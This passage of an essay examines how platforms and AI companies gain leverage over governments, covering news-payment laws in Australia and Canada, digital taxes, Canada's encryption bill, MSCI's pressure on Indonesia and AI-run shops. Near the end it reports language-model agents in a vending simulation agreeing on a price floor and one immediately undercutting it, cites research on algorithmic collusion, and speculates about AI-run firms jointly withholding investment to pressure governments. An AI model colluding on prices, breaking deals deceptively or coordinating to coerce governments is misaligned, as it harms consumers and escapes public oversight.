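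In Austin, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace the city's rules, but 56 per cent of voters rejected their proposal. The companies left two days later. Local rivals, including a non-profit service, soon took many of their passengers, so the city had less reason to back down. Uber and Lyft had more success with the Texas legislature, which replaced all city rules with a state law that did not require drivers' fingerprints. Airbnb likewise appealed to a higher level of government when it took its disputes with Paris and Barcelona to the European Union.

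### Australia and Canada

The Australian and Canadian news laws make a good comparison because they were similar. Both were meant to make large platforms pay news publishers, and if the two sides could not agree, both let an arbitrator choose between their final offers.

Google had been using its own services to campaign against the Australian plan since 2020, according to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers rights in California*. In January 2021 it said it would have to withdraw its search engine if the law went ahead unchanged. Microsoft offered Bing as a replacement, and Google began to sign deals with publishers instead of withdrawing. Facebook (now Meta) blocked news on 18 February. It also blocked the pages of health departments and emergency services, days before Australia's first Covid vaccinations, but said it had blocked those pages by mistake.

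Five days after Facebook blocked news in Australia, the government offered to amend its proposed law on payments for news, and Facebook restored news. The compulsory rules would apply only to a platform that the treasurer had formally named, after considering the deals the platform had already made. No treasurer has named one, but Google and Facebook paid publishers anyway, so both sides could claim to have won in 2021. In 2024, Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would not renew its deals.

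In June 2023, Canada passed the Online News Act, which requires large platforms to compensate news publishers. Meta began blocking news in Canada in August and did not reach a deal to restore it. Google also threatened to remove Canadian news, but in November it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, well below the C$172 million the government had estimated it would owe. The government stopped advertising on Facebook and Instagram but kept the law.

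Meta may have acted differently in the two countries because Australia's law was easier to avoid. The Australian treasurer could hold off applying it to a company indefinitely, while Canada's law applied to any platform that met its conditions unless the regulator granted an exemption. Meta also had more reason to resist by 2023, because other countries were considering similar laws and a payment in Canada might have set a price for all of them. Two years separate the cases, so it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

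Google and Meta faced the same law in Canada in the same year, which makes them easier to compare. Removing news would have made Google's search results worse, and its users could have switched to a rival. Meta said that news made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it could drop news and keep its users. Meta therefore had a better outside option than Google, much as HSBC had a better one than Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008.

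### News use after Meta's block

Meta's confidence about its users seems to have been justified. Reuters reported in August 2023 that independent tracking firms had found little change in how many Canadians used Facebook or how long they spent on it.

Publishers did much worse. In *Old News, New Reality* (2024), the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, compared activity before and after the block. Canadian news outlets lost 85 per cent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They did not recover this on other platforms, and their total engagement on social media fell by 43 per cent. About 30 per cent of local outlets stopped posting on social media altogether. The researchers estimated that Canadians saw news on Meta's platforms 11 million fewer times a day.

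Engagement is an imperfect measure of news use, since some people may have gone straight to newspapers' websites, though evidence from Spain suggests that many do not. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues found that users of Google's Spanish news service read about 20 per cent less news overall after Google closed it in 2014 over a similar law.

The Canadian researchers also found that about three-quarters of Canadians did not know about the block. Some users kept sharing news as screenshots. This case is hard to reconcile with any account in which angry users decide the result, because most users did not know there was anything to be angry about. They put little pressure on the government to repeal the law or on Meta to bring news back, even while wildfires forced thousands of Canadians from their homes in August 2023.

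Australia has since tried to stop platforms from avoiding payment by dropping news, as Meta did in Canada. A law passed on 20 August 2026 imposes a levy of 2.5 per cent on the local advertising revenue of Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn unless they make deals with eight news businesses. The levy is due whether or not a platform carries news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). Deals with publishers reduce the bill (AdNews, 2026, *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament*). To avoid both the levy and the deals, a company would have to give up its Australian advertising business, which would usually cost far more than paying.

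### Leaving and withholding a feature

Complete withdrawals are rare because they are expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The Act became law in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with it.

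Withholding one feature costs a company less than leaving a country. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that customers stored on its servers, according to press reports. Apple stopped offering British customers Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that prevents even Apple from reading most of their stored files. Some customers lost a product they valued, but the withdrawal also partly met the government's aim, because Apple could now hand over those customers' files if it received a warrant. The remaining dispute was largely about users outside Britain. In August 2025 the American director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that the government had issued a new order covering only British users.

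Apple also withheld features in the European Union. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to make some iPhone functions work with other companies' products. In September 2025 Apple asked the European Commission to repeal the law, warned that it might eventually have to stop selling some products in Europe, and said the law had delayed features such as live translation through its earphones. The Commission refused, and Apple released the translation feature in Europe that December. A full withdrawal was unlikely because Apple's sales region for Europe, which also includes India, the Middle East and Africa, brings in more than a quarter of its revenue.

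A delayed feature is hard to interpret, because the company may need time to comply or may be using the delay to turn customers against the rules.

### Retaliation by the home government

A company can also rely on its own government to put pressure on another. Governments have done this more than once in response to digital services taxes. These taxes apply to a company's revenue from users in the taxing country rather than to its profit, so the company can't avoid them by reporting its profit in a low-tax country such as Ireland. Most of the companies that pay them are American.

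Canada's digital services tax took 3 per cent of any digital revenue over C$20 million a year that large companies earned from Canadian users, and it applied to revenue from 2022 onwards. The parliamentary budget officer had expected it to raise about C$7.2 billion over five years. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump ended trade talks with Canada because of the tax and promised new tariffs within a week. Canada announced on 29 June that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

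No platform had to threaten to leave Canada. About three-quarters of Canada's exported goods went to the United States, so new tariffs could have cost the country far more than the tax would have raised. The companies' power does not fully explain the withdrawal of the tax. They had lobbied against it, but American governments of both parties had opposed such taxes for their own reasons, and Trump wanted concessions from Canada on other subjects. The talks resumed after Canada withdrew the tax, but Trump broke them off again in October over a television advertisement.

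Other governments have responded differently. India abolished its levy on online advertising in 2025 while negotiating with Washington. France introduced a digital services tax in 2019 and kept it despite American tariff threats, and Britain kept its own when it reached a trade agreement with the United States in May 2025. Australia went ahead with its news levy although the White House had called the draft "foreign extortion", according to *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* (Gray, 2026). The final rate was higher than the draft's 2.25 per cent, although the government had made other changes by then. American pressure does not always work, and its success probably depends partly on how much the target relies on trade with the United States.

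### Canada's encryption bill in 2026

Canada faces new exit threats over Bill C-22, which would give police and intelligence agencies easier access to data that communications companies hold. By June 2026, Signal, the search company DuckDuckGo and several VPN providers were considering leaving or cutting back their services (Global News, *Signal, DuckDuckGo among firms weighing Canada exit over lawful access bill*). Meta later said it would consider withdrawing its encrypted services if the bill passed without further changes (TRT Haber, *Meta, hizmetlerini Kanada'dan çekmeyi değerlendiriyor*). Apple told senators that it would not build a way around its encryption (Blake 2026, *Apple and Google Tell Senators Why Canada’s Spy Bill Is a Bad Idea*).

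These threats have not stopped the bill. The government cut short debate in the House of Commons in June, and the Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December. Senators had first rejected, by 49 to 13, an amendment to protect end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Geist (2026) recounts in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that one senator called the amendment harmful to the bill, and also unnecessary because the bill did not affect such encryption. If the senator is right that the bill does not affect it, Signal has no reason to leave.

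The companies may still have had some influence. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Senate committee had narrowed the definition of a "systemic vulnerability" and required the government to show that each new obligation was necessary and proportionate. But privacy advocates wanted similar changes, and the government opposed the necessity requirement, which the House of Commons could still remove.

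Signal's threat is more believable than most. It is a non-profit funded mainly by donations and sells no advertising, so it would lose little money by leaving, and building a weakness into its service for Canada could ruin its reputation everywhere. Meta has already shown that it is willing to withdraw news from Canada for years. However, it lost few users by doing so, whereas withdrawing WhatsApp would mean losing all of the app's Canadian users.

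Supporters of the bill argue that American law already contains a similar decryption clause. Geist replies that the American law excludes messaging services. If he is right, Signal can still operate in the United States without accepting such a rule, so its outside option is better than if both countries had the same law.

### Threats that never become public

Governments conceded little to most of the public threats in the table. This may be because threats to leave are weak, or because the strongest ones never become public. Suppose companies privately warn ministers about 20 bills, and ministers drop 12 of them. The companies then go public about the other 8 and stop one. Someone who counted only public threats would find that companies win one time in eight, although they stopped 13 of the 20 bills.

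In Georgia, for example, Apple made its threat in private, the bill died, and the public learned of the threat only because people involved talked to a reporter. In June 2023 Time published documents showing that OpenAI had quietly lobbied European officials the year before, urging them not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The final Act did not classify them that way. Altman's public threat had no visible effect. The private lobbying may have helped to secure this outcome, though other companies and some governments also wanted it.

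A company may also make a threat public for reasons unrelated to the government it is threatening. Meta's long block on news in Canada was a warning to every other country considering a news law. If some of them dropped their plans as a result, the block succeeded there without a direct threat.

Researchers could reduce this bias by starting with bills instead of threats. They could list every app store or encryption bill that legislators drafted in a group of countries over ten years, find out which stalled, and then use interviews and released documents to see what companies had said about each. This list would still leave out nondecisions.

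## How governments and AI companies depend on each other

AI companies can withhold a service, as Meta did with news in Canada, or hold back investment, as manufacturers could in Lindblom's account. People still make the main decisions at the large AI companies, so the same tests apply to these companies as to carmakers and banks. One test is how much the government and the company would each lose without the other, and another is whether officials change their plans because they expect that loss.

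### AI spending and American growth

In May 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that AI had supplied 75 per cent of American growth in the first quarter. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) gives a similar share, with investment in information-processing equipment, software and research contributing 1.52 percentage points of the 2 per cent growth. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimated that AI contributed only 0.73 points out of 2.1, or about a third, according to *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (Axios, 2026).

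More than half of the gap between these estimates comes from imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers, of which $80 million pays for parts from Taiwan and South Korea. The purchase adds only $20 million to American output, so cancelling it would directly remove only that amount. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, therefore subtract net imports of computers and parts. They warn that the national accounts have no separate line for AI, so any such estimate depends on which categories it includes.

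Spending rose again in the third quarter, when investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The Commerce Department later raised its estimate of overall growth to 4.3 per cent. The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from that growth as AI-related investment added.

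| Quarter | Estimate by | Points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 before subtracting imports, 0.14 after |
| Early 2026 | Bove | 1.52 before subtracting imports |
| Early 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 before subtracting imports, 0.73 after |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | Close to zero after subtracting imports; excludes construction |

Some estimates are higher. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. Officials who believe Sacks's figure have more reason to fear a fall in AI investment than officials who believe the Federal Reserve's.

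### Share prices and tax receipts

AI companies also affect growth through share prices, because people tend to spend more when their savings gain value. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth only kept pace with inflation in 2026. That difference is nearly as large as the Federal Reserve economists' figure for AI investment in the first quarter, although AI is only one reason shares have risen.

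Feng (2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险*, describes a Bloomberg simulation in which American shares fall by 20 per cent, borrowing becomes harder and data-centre investment pauses. American growth almost stops, and world output is 1.3 per cent lower in the first year. The simulation combines several shocks, so it does not isolate the effect of the investment pause.

California's budget is unusually exposed to the stock market because the state relies heavily on income tax from people who own shares. In May 2026 its Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises legislators on the budget, forecast $25 billion more from the state's three largest taxes than the governor's budget had assumed. CalTax (2026) quotes the office as attributing almost all the difference to higher income tax receipts, driven by enthusiasm about AI and the related stock market boom. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public then brought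 the state roughly $1 billion in November alone (Sisney, 2026, *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*). If the boom ended abruptly in 2027, the state's annual deficit could reach $35 billion by 2028–29 (Yu, 2026, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*).

State Senator Jacqui Irwin told Capitol Weekly that the budget "is at the mercy of the stock market". The budget depends on share prices whether or not companies lobby. This dependence gives companies leverage over a particular bill only if legislators expect the bill to lower share prices. A requirement to publish safety tests, for instance, might barely affect share prices.

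### AI systems inside government

*Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) describes a "privatization-dependency loop", in which a government agency hires a technology company because the agency lacks the skills to do the work itself. The agency then loses the ability to manage without the company, which uses its position to influence the next contract. Oil companies and the United Fruit Company once had great influence over American policy, but the US government never needed them to store its records or run its communications.

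The first half of this loop is structural because the agency depends on the company whether or not anyone lobbies. The second half also depends on instrumental power, such as the influence of the industry-funded advisers in Congress that Späth and Molinero Junior describe.

A dispute in early 2026 shows roughly how hard it is to replace a supplier. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the models but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. A federal judge suspended the order in March. The six-month phase-out suggests that the department could not switch immediately but expected to manage with a rival's models. Replacing the company that hosts an agency's data would probably take longer.

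### What companies need from governments

AI companies depend on governments for permission more than for money. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). In the 1960s, by contrast, the US government paid for two-thirds of the research at companies that made electrical equipment, according to Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026).

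The supply of chips gives several governments power over the AI industry. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market split equally among four companies scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The use of leading AI models scores about 1,150, but the advanced packaging that joins a chip's parts scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000. China produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Akimitsu argues that the main danger is losing such an input altogether, because even a large price rise would add little to the cost of the final product.

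Companies also need electricity and land. Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015. The Irish regulator now requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand, and to add renewable power (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*).

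An AI company has the most leverage over a government before it builds a data center, when it can still choose another site. Afterwards it cannot move the building or the power line. But its processors lose value quickly, so it regains some leverage every few years when it decides whether to buy new ones for that site.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had no quick way to identify foreign users, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that officials acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners, and on 1 July Anthropic restored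 Fable internationally with tighter safeguards.

Officials forced one of the world's most valuable AI companies to withdraw its best products without a new law or published criteria. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the official framework is voluntary.

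This is strong evidence that the state can prevail over one company, but weaker evidence that it can prevail over the whole industry, because customers could turn to OpenAI or Google in the meantime and the order did not stop anyone from building data centres. As with the banks in 2008, a government may be able to coerce any one firm while still needing the sector. New safeguards could explain the models' return after 19 days, but so could customer complaints or private pressure from the company.

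### Chip controls and Chinese laboratories

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a further rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times that month said the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all access to this computing power.

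The controls have slowed Chinese laboratories without stopping them. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anybody with enough computing power can download and run. Woodward and Rogoyski report a test in which models tried to break into a simulated company network. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times.

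The controls also cost American chipmakers sales, a loss the government accepted for the sake of security. Lobbying has still had an effect. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argued against the limits for years, and in 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let it sell some restricted chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

### Voters who refuse data centres

On 3 November 2026 Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents of the data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

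Lindblom's argument suggests that towns will welcome the investment. But a data centre needs few workers once it is built, so a town that refuses one gives up little lasting employment. It may also avoid some costs. Marciniak cites a study for the state of Virginia estimating that the power plants and lines needed to meet future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill.

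The votes also bypassed officials, who would have had to worry about the local budget and meet the developers' lobbyists. The votes show that local dependence on this kind of investment is weak. They are weaker evidence about national dependence, because a company refused by one county can build in another. But if most counties refused, the national boom would slow, and Bloomberg's analyst lists political opposition to data centres among the risks to the boom.

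### Officials who hold back

Some officials have said openly that they fear the economic cost of restricting AI. Sacks wrote that stopping progress in AI would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", and added that growth was popular even if AI was not. While in office, he had told technology leaders and legislators that slowing AI would damage growth. Block attributes almost exactly this reasoning to state managers. But Sacks came from the technology industry and may have opposed restrictions anyway, so his statements don't show whether he was motivated by fear of lost investment or by sympathy for business.

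Tariffs are a better test, because President Trump plainly wanted them. AI-related products made up 23 per cent of American imports in 2025, yet Axios reports that the administration largely shielded many of them from its broad tariffs. Taxing those imports would have made data centres more expensive while the government was counting on them for growth. Technology companies were also asking for exemptions, and officials wanted to stay ahead of China, so the fear of losing investment was probably only part of the reason.

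California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic misuse. He began his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by size instead of by how people used them. A month before the veto, OpenAI had warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. If that warning influenced Newsom, OpenAI used structural power strategically, through lobbying. A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law on transparency. The industry's importance may have limited the kind of regulation he would accept, though it did not rule out regulation altogether.

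### Company dominance, mutual dependence or coalition

Späth and Molinero Junior think that growing dependence could end in companies capturing the state. If companies already dominated the government, we would expect it to give way in an open conflict, but it did not give way to Anthropic in June 2026. However, Anthropic had close rivals, and no American government has confronted Microsoft or Amazon in the same way, though many agencies rely on their computers every day.

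Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, reject the idea that states and AI companies are in a contest that one side must win. They sort events into four groups, according to whether a state or a company acts and whether it strengthens or weakens the other. The tariff exemptions and the June order both fit this scheme, but almost any event would, and the scheme does not predict who will prevail. Singh and Reuel also concede that it is hard to tell whether companies weaken states on purpose.

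Common Wealth, a think tank that favours public control of digital technology, describes the two sides as "frenemies" in a ruling coalition. Its evidence is largely about instrumental power. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a national commission on AI whose members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The coalition account explains why Washington threatens countries that tax American platforms. It fits the June order less well, because that order hurt an American company and its American customers as well as foreigners.

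The American evidence best fits mutual but unequal dependence. The government was stronger when it acted against one company on security grounds, and more cautious about measures such as tariffs, which would have raised costs for the whole industry.

### Countries that buy AI from abroad

Most governments can neither order a leading AI company to withdraw a model nor stop another government from doing so. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems. In June 2026 businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning because of a decision in Washington. France's president said that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

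A country that only buys AI services has little AI investment to lose, so the fall in investment that Lindblom expected after policies business dislikes hardly applies. It could still lose a service if a company withdrew, and that threat is more believable in a small market. OpenAI soon took back its 2023 remark about leaving the European Union, but leaving a country of five million people would cost it far less. Singapore could lose investment as well as services, because technology supplied 17.7 per cent of its output in 2024. Singh and Reuel suggest that companies could deter strict rules there merely by threatening to relocate, but they give no example of Singapore dropping a rule for this reason.

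Small countries are in a stronger position if they control something the companies need. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan does most of the advanced chip packaging. Ireland could set conditions because companies wanted connections to its grid. In 2024, a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre because the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and said its new proposal would use air cooling instead.

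The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 70 per cent of the world's main type of computer memory, so a fall in American data-centre spending would reduce South Korea's exports even if its government had done nothing to alarm investors.

Governments can also prepare for losing access to AI models. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny it the use of GPS. A rival to the leading AI models would be much harder to sustain, because the cost of training them has been multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year. Open-weight models are a cheaper precaution. A government that runs one on its own computers can keep using its copy whatever the US or Chinese government decides. But many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and China could restrict later versions.

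## Automated investment and firms run by AI

People still decide where the large AI companies build data centres, but software already makes some investment decisions elsewhere. *Automated capital allocation* is investment decided by fixed rules, algorithms or AI systems, with little or no human judgment in each case. An *AI-run firm* is a company in which AI systems make the main business decisions, whoever legally owns it. Lindblom and Block wrote about human investors and managers, but their argument may also apply when software makes the decisions.

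### The five steps without human investors

| Step | What it requires | Does it need a human investor? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Private firms and investors decide most investment | Control of the money outside government | No |
| 2. A policy changes expected profit | Some way of forecasting profit | No |
| 3. Lower expected profit reduces investment | A rule or habit of moving money towards better returns | No, but some automated investors have no such rule |
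| 4. Lower investment costs jobs, revenue and votes | Workers, taxpayers and voters | No, but it needs citizens who notice the loss |
| 5. Officials foresee this and hold back | Officials who can predict the reaction | No, but unfamiliar software may be harder to predict |

An AI system built to maximise returns would satisfy step 3 at least as reliably as a human manager, who might keep a factory open out of loyalty to a town. Ministers would face the same loss of investment, whether or not this counts as power.

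The argument therefore allows for automated investors, but the largest group of them mostly does not behave as step 3 requires.

### Index funds and the companies that write the rules

An index fund buys the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500, in proportion to their weight on the list. Petry, Fichtner and Heemskerk (2019), in *Steering capital*, report that investors took almost $3.2 trillion out of funds with human stock-pickers between 2006 and 2018 and put more than $3.1 trillion into index funds. Index funds in effect delegate their investment decisions to the companies that compile the lists, known as index providers. Three of these, MSCI, S&P Dow Jones Indices and FTSE Russell, have almost 80 per cent of the market.

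In one respect, an automated index fund puts less pressure on a government than the human manager it replaced. As *The New Permanent Universal Owners* explains, index funds do not buy and sell on expected earnings. Suppose a fund holds £100 billion of shares, of which £2 billion are in one country. The country raises its tax on profits, and its share prices fall by 10 per cent, reducing the fund's holding there to £1.8 billion. Most indices weight companies by their market value, so the country's weight in the index falls as much as its weight in the fund, and the fund has no reason to trade. A human manager who expected further falls might have sold.

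But if the index provider drops the country from the list, the fund has to sell all £1.8 billion, whatever the price. MSCI classifies countries by their economic development, the size and liquidity of their stock markets, and how easily foreign investors can get in and out. Petry and colleagues find that this ease of access decides most cases. A tax on profits or a law on trade unions does not in itself change a country's class, so the pressure is strong but narrow, much like the pressure Mosley found that bond investors put on rich countries.

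Governments respond to pressure from index providers such as MSCI. In 2015 Peru's finance minister hurried to New York over rumours that MSCI might downgrade the country, and Peru kept its status after changing its financial regulations. China appears to have made concessions on market access before MSCI decided in 2017 to add its domestic shares gradually. One person interviewed by Petry and colleagues was amazed that a private organisation could get Chinese officials to make such concessions, although other observers suspected that China had put pressure on MSCI.

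People write the rules for automatic selling and sometimes bend them. In 2008 the S&P 500 committee kept the insurer AIG in the index after its bailout, although AIG no longer met the requirements, because removing it might have sent the market down again. In 2018 three Indian stock exchanges stopped supplying data for products that traded abroad. The index provider MSCI used its structural power strategically by urging them to reconsider and mentioning a possible change in India's classification.

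An index rule also helped to defeat Unilever's move to Rotterdam, which the Dutch dividend tax cut was meant to secure, though the rule had nothing to do with Dutch taxes. The company's British shareholders objected to a single headquarters there partly because Unilever would have dropped out of the FTSE 100, and funds that tracked the index would have had to sell their shares.

### Indonesia and MSCI in 2026

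In January 2026 MSCI warned that it might downgrade Indonesia because investors could not see who owned many of the country's listed companies and suspected coordinated trading. The Jakarta Post's *What is MSCI and what has it done to Indonesia's stock market* (2026) reports that the main share index fell by as much as 16.7 per cent in two days. *Indonesia exchange CEO steps down as MSCI reform pressure mounts* (Wirayani and Vishnoi, 2026) reports that within the week officials doubled the minimum share of a company that must be open to public trading, to 15 per cent, and the head of the stock exchange resigned.

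MSCI had not removed Indonesia from any index, so index funds did not yet have to sell. Goldman Sachs had warned that outflows could exceed $13 billion in an extreme case. Most of the early sellers were probably people who expected the funds to sell later, or who expected others to think so. The automated rule therefore had its effect because people, both investors and officials, anticipated it.

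Other factors make this case hard to interpret. Investors were already worried about Indonesia's budget deficit and the sudden departure of its finance minister, and they had complained for years that a few rich families controlled the largest companies. Officials may have wanted the reform anyway. The reform also went against the interests of some of the country's most powerful business owners, so foreign investors gained at the expense of domestic ones.

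Despite the concessions, MSCI went further in October and proposed removing Indonesian shares from its emerging-market indices altogether. It will decide by the end of June 2027. The Indonesian market has lost more than 40 per cent since January, according to AsiaOne's *MSCI denies softer stance on Indonesia's market status, review ongoing* (2026). *MSCI denies assurances to Indonesia over market downgrade, says review remains unchanged* (Baharudin, 2026) cites a report that President Prabowo Subianto had discussed the proposal with MSCI's chief executive. MSCI denied offering any assurances, but a president who objects to an index provider's decision can still speak to the person who runs the company.

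### Trading algorithms and AI fund managers

Trading algorithms can react to news within a fraction of a second, but they also react to each other. On 6 May 2010 an American fund used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts linked to the S&P 500. The US regulators' joint report found that the algorithm set its pace by the volume of trading and ignored price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. American share prices fell by about 9 per cent at the worst point and recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

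No government policy caused that fall. If a finance minister had been announcing a tax at the time, officials might well have blamed the tax. Fast markets give officials a quicker signal of how investors feel about a policy, but the signal is sometimes false. A false signal can still affect policy, because step 5 depends only on what officials believe.

Some funds go further and let AI choose what to buy. In 2024 the hedge fund company Bridgewater started a fund of about $2 billion that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning, under human supervision. Such a fund forecasts returns, so it meets step 3, unlike an index fund. But it is very small compared with the trillions of dollars in index funds.

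### Shops and vending machines run by AI

The AI-run firms that researchers have studied so far are shops, cafés and vending machines. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic concluded that the model had made too many mistakes, such as selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, to run the business successfully. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in a later phase, but customers could still manipulate the software and it still ran into legal problems.

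In a larger trial, Anthropic's partner, the safety company Andon Labs, has since taken a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and given an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes an SFGATE reporter who visited and found that by September 2026 about $60,000 was left and sales did not cover the cost of running the AI. At the company's café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

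Luna also dismissed an employee, though with a lot of help. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told the agent to look up the policy and reassess the employee. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

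Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than the models in Andon Labs' latest simulations, so the shop's losses are weak evidence of what a newer model could do with the same money. In September Andon Labs released Pion, an agent intended to run any company, as a research preview with a waiting list.

These experiments test whether AI can run a business, but they provide almost no evidence about its leverage over governments. A shop with a few employees has no such leverage, whoever manages it. The experiments also leave out the choice of where to invest, which matters most to Lindblom's argument. A more relevant experiment would let AI agents open shops in either of two cities, then raise taxes in one and record how many agents moved and what they told the city council.

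### High prices without an agreement

Firms that raise prices together usually need some understanding with each other, and competition authorities look for evidence of it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without one. Simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in competition with each other in a simulated market. They could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one undercut the others, the others lowered their prices for a while and then gradually raised them again, which made undercutting unprofitable.

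In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found similar behaviour in agents that used large language models. When asked to maximise long-run profit, the agents set prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. This evidence is less direct because the researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how the stations set prices.

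In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete in Vending-Bench, its simulation of running a vending business for a year. The models could email each other under pseudonyms. According to an account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Each bottle cost $1.50, so if customers wanted 300 bottles and always chose the cheapest, the three sellers would have earned $65 each by keeping the agreement, while one that undercut the others by a cent would have earned $192. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 nevertheless finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

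Lindblom's mechanism can work without collusion, but if AI-run firms can learn to keep prices high together, they might also learn to hold back investment together after a tax rise. This would be an investment strike with no agreement to discover. Nobody has observed one, and there are reasons to think it would be harder to sustain than high prices. A firm that holds back gives up profitable projects, while every firm gains if the government backs down, including those that kept investing. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' study also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and a government passes only a few tax bills. Language models can skip some of that practice. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor soon after learning that the machines would compete, though its next move shows how quickly such an arrangement can break down.

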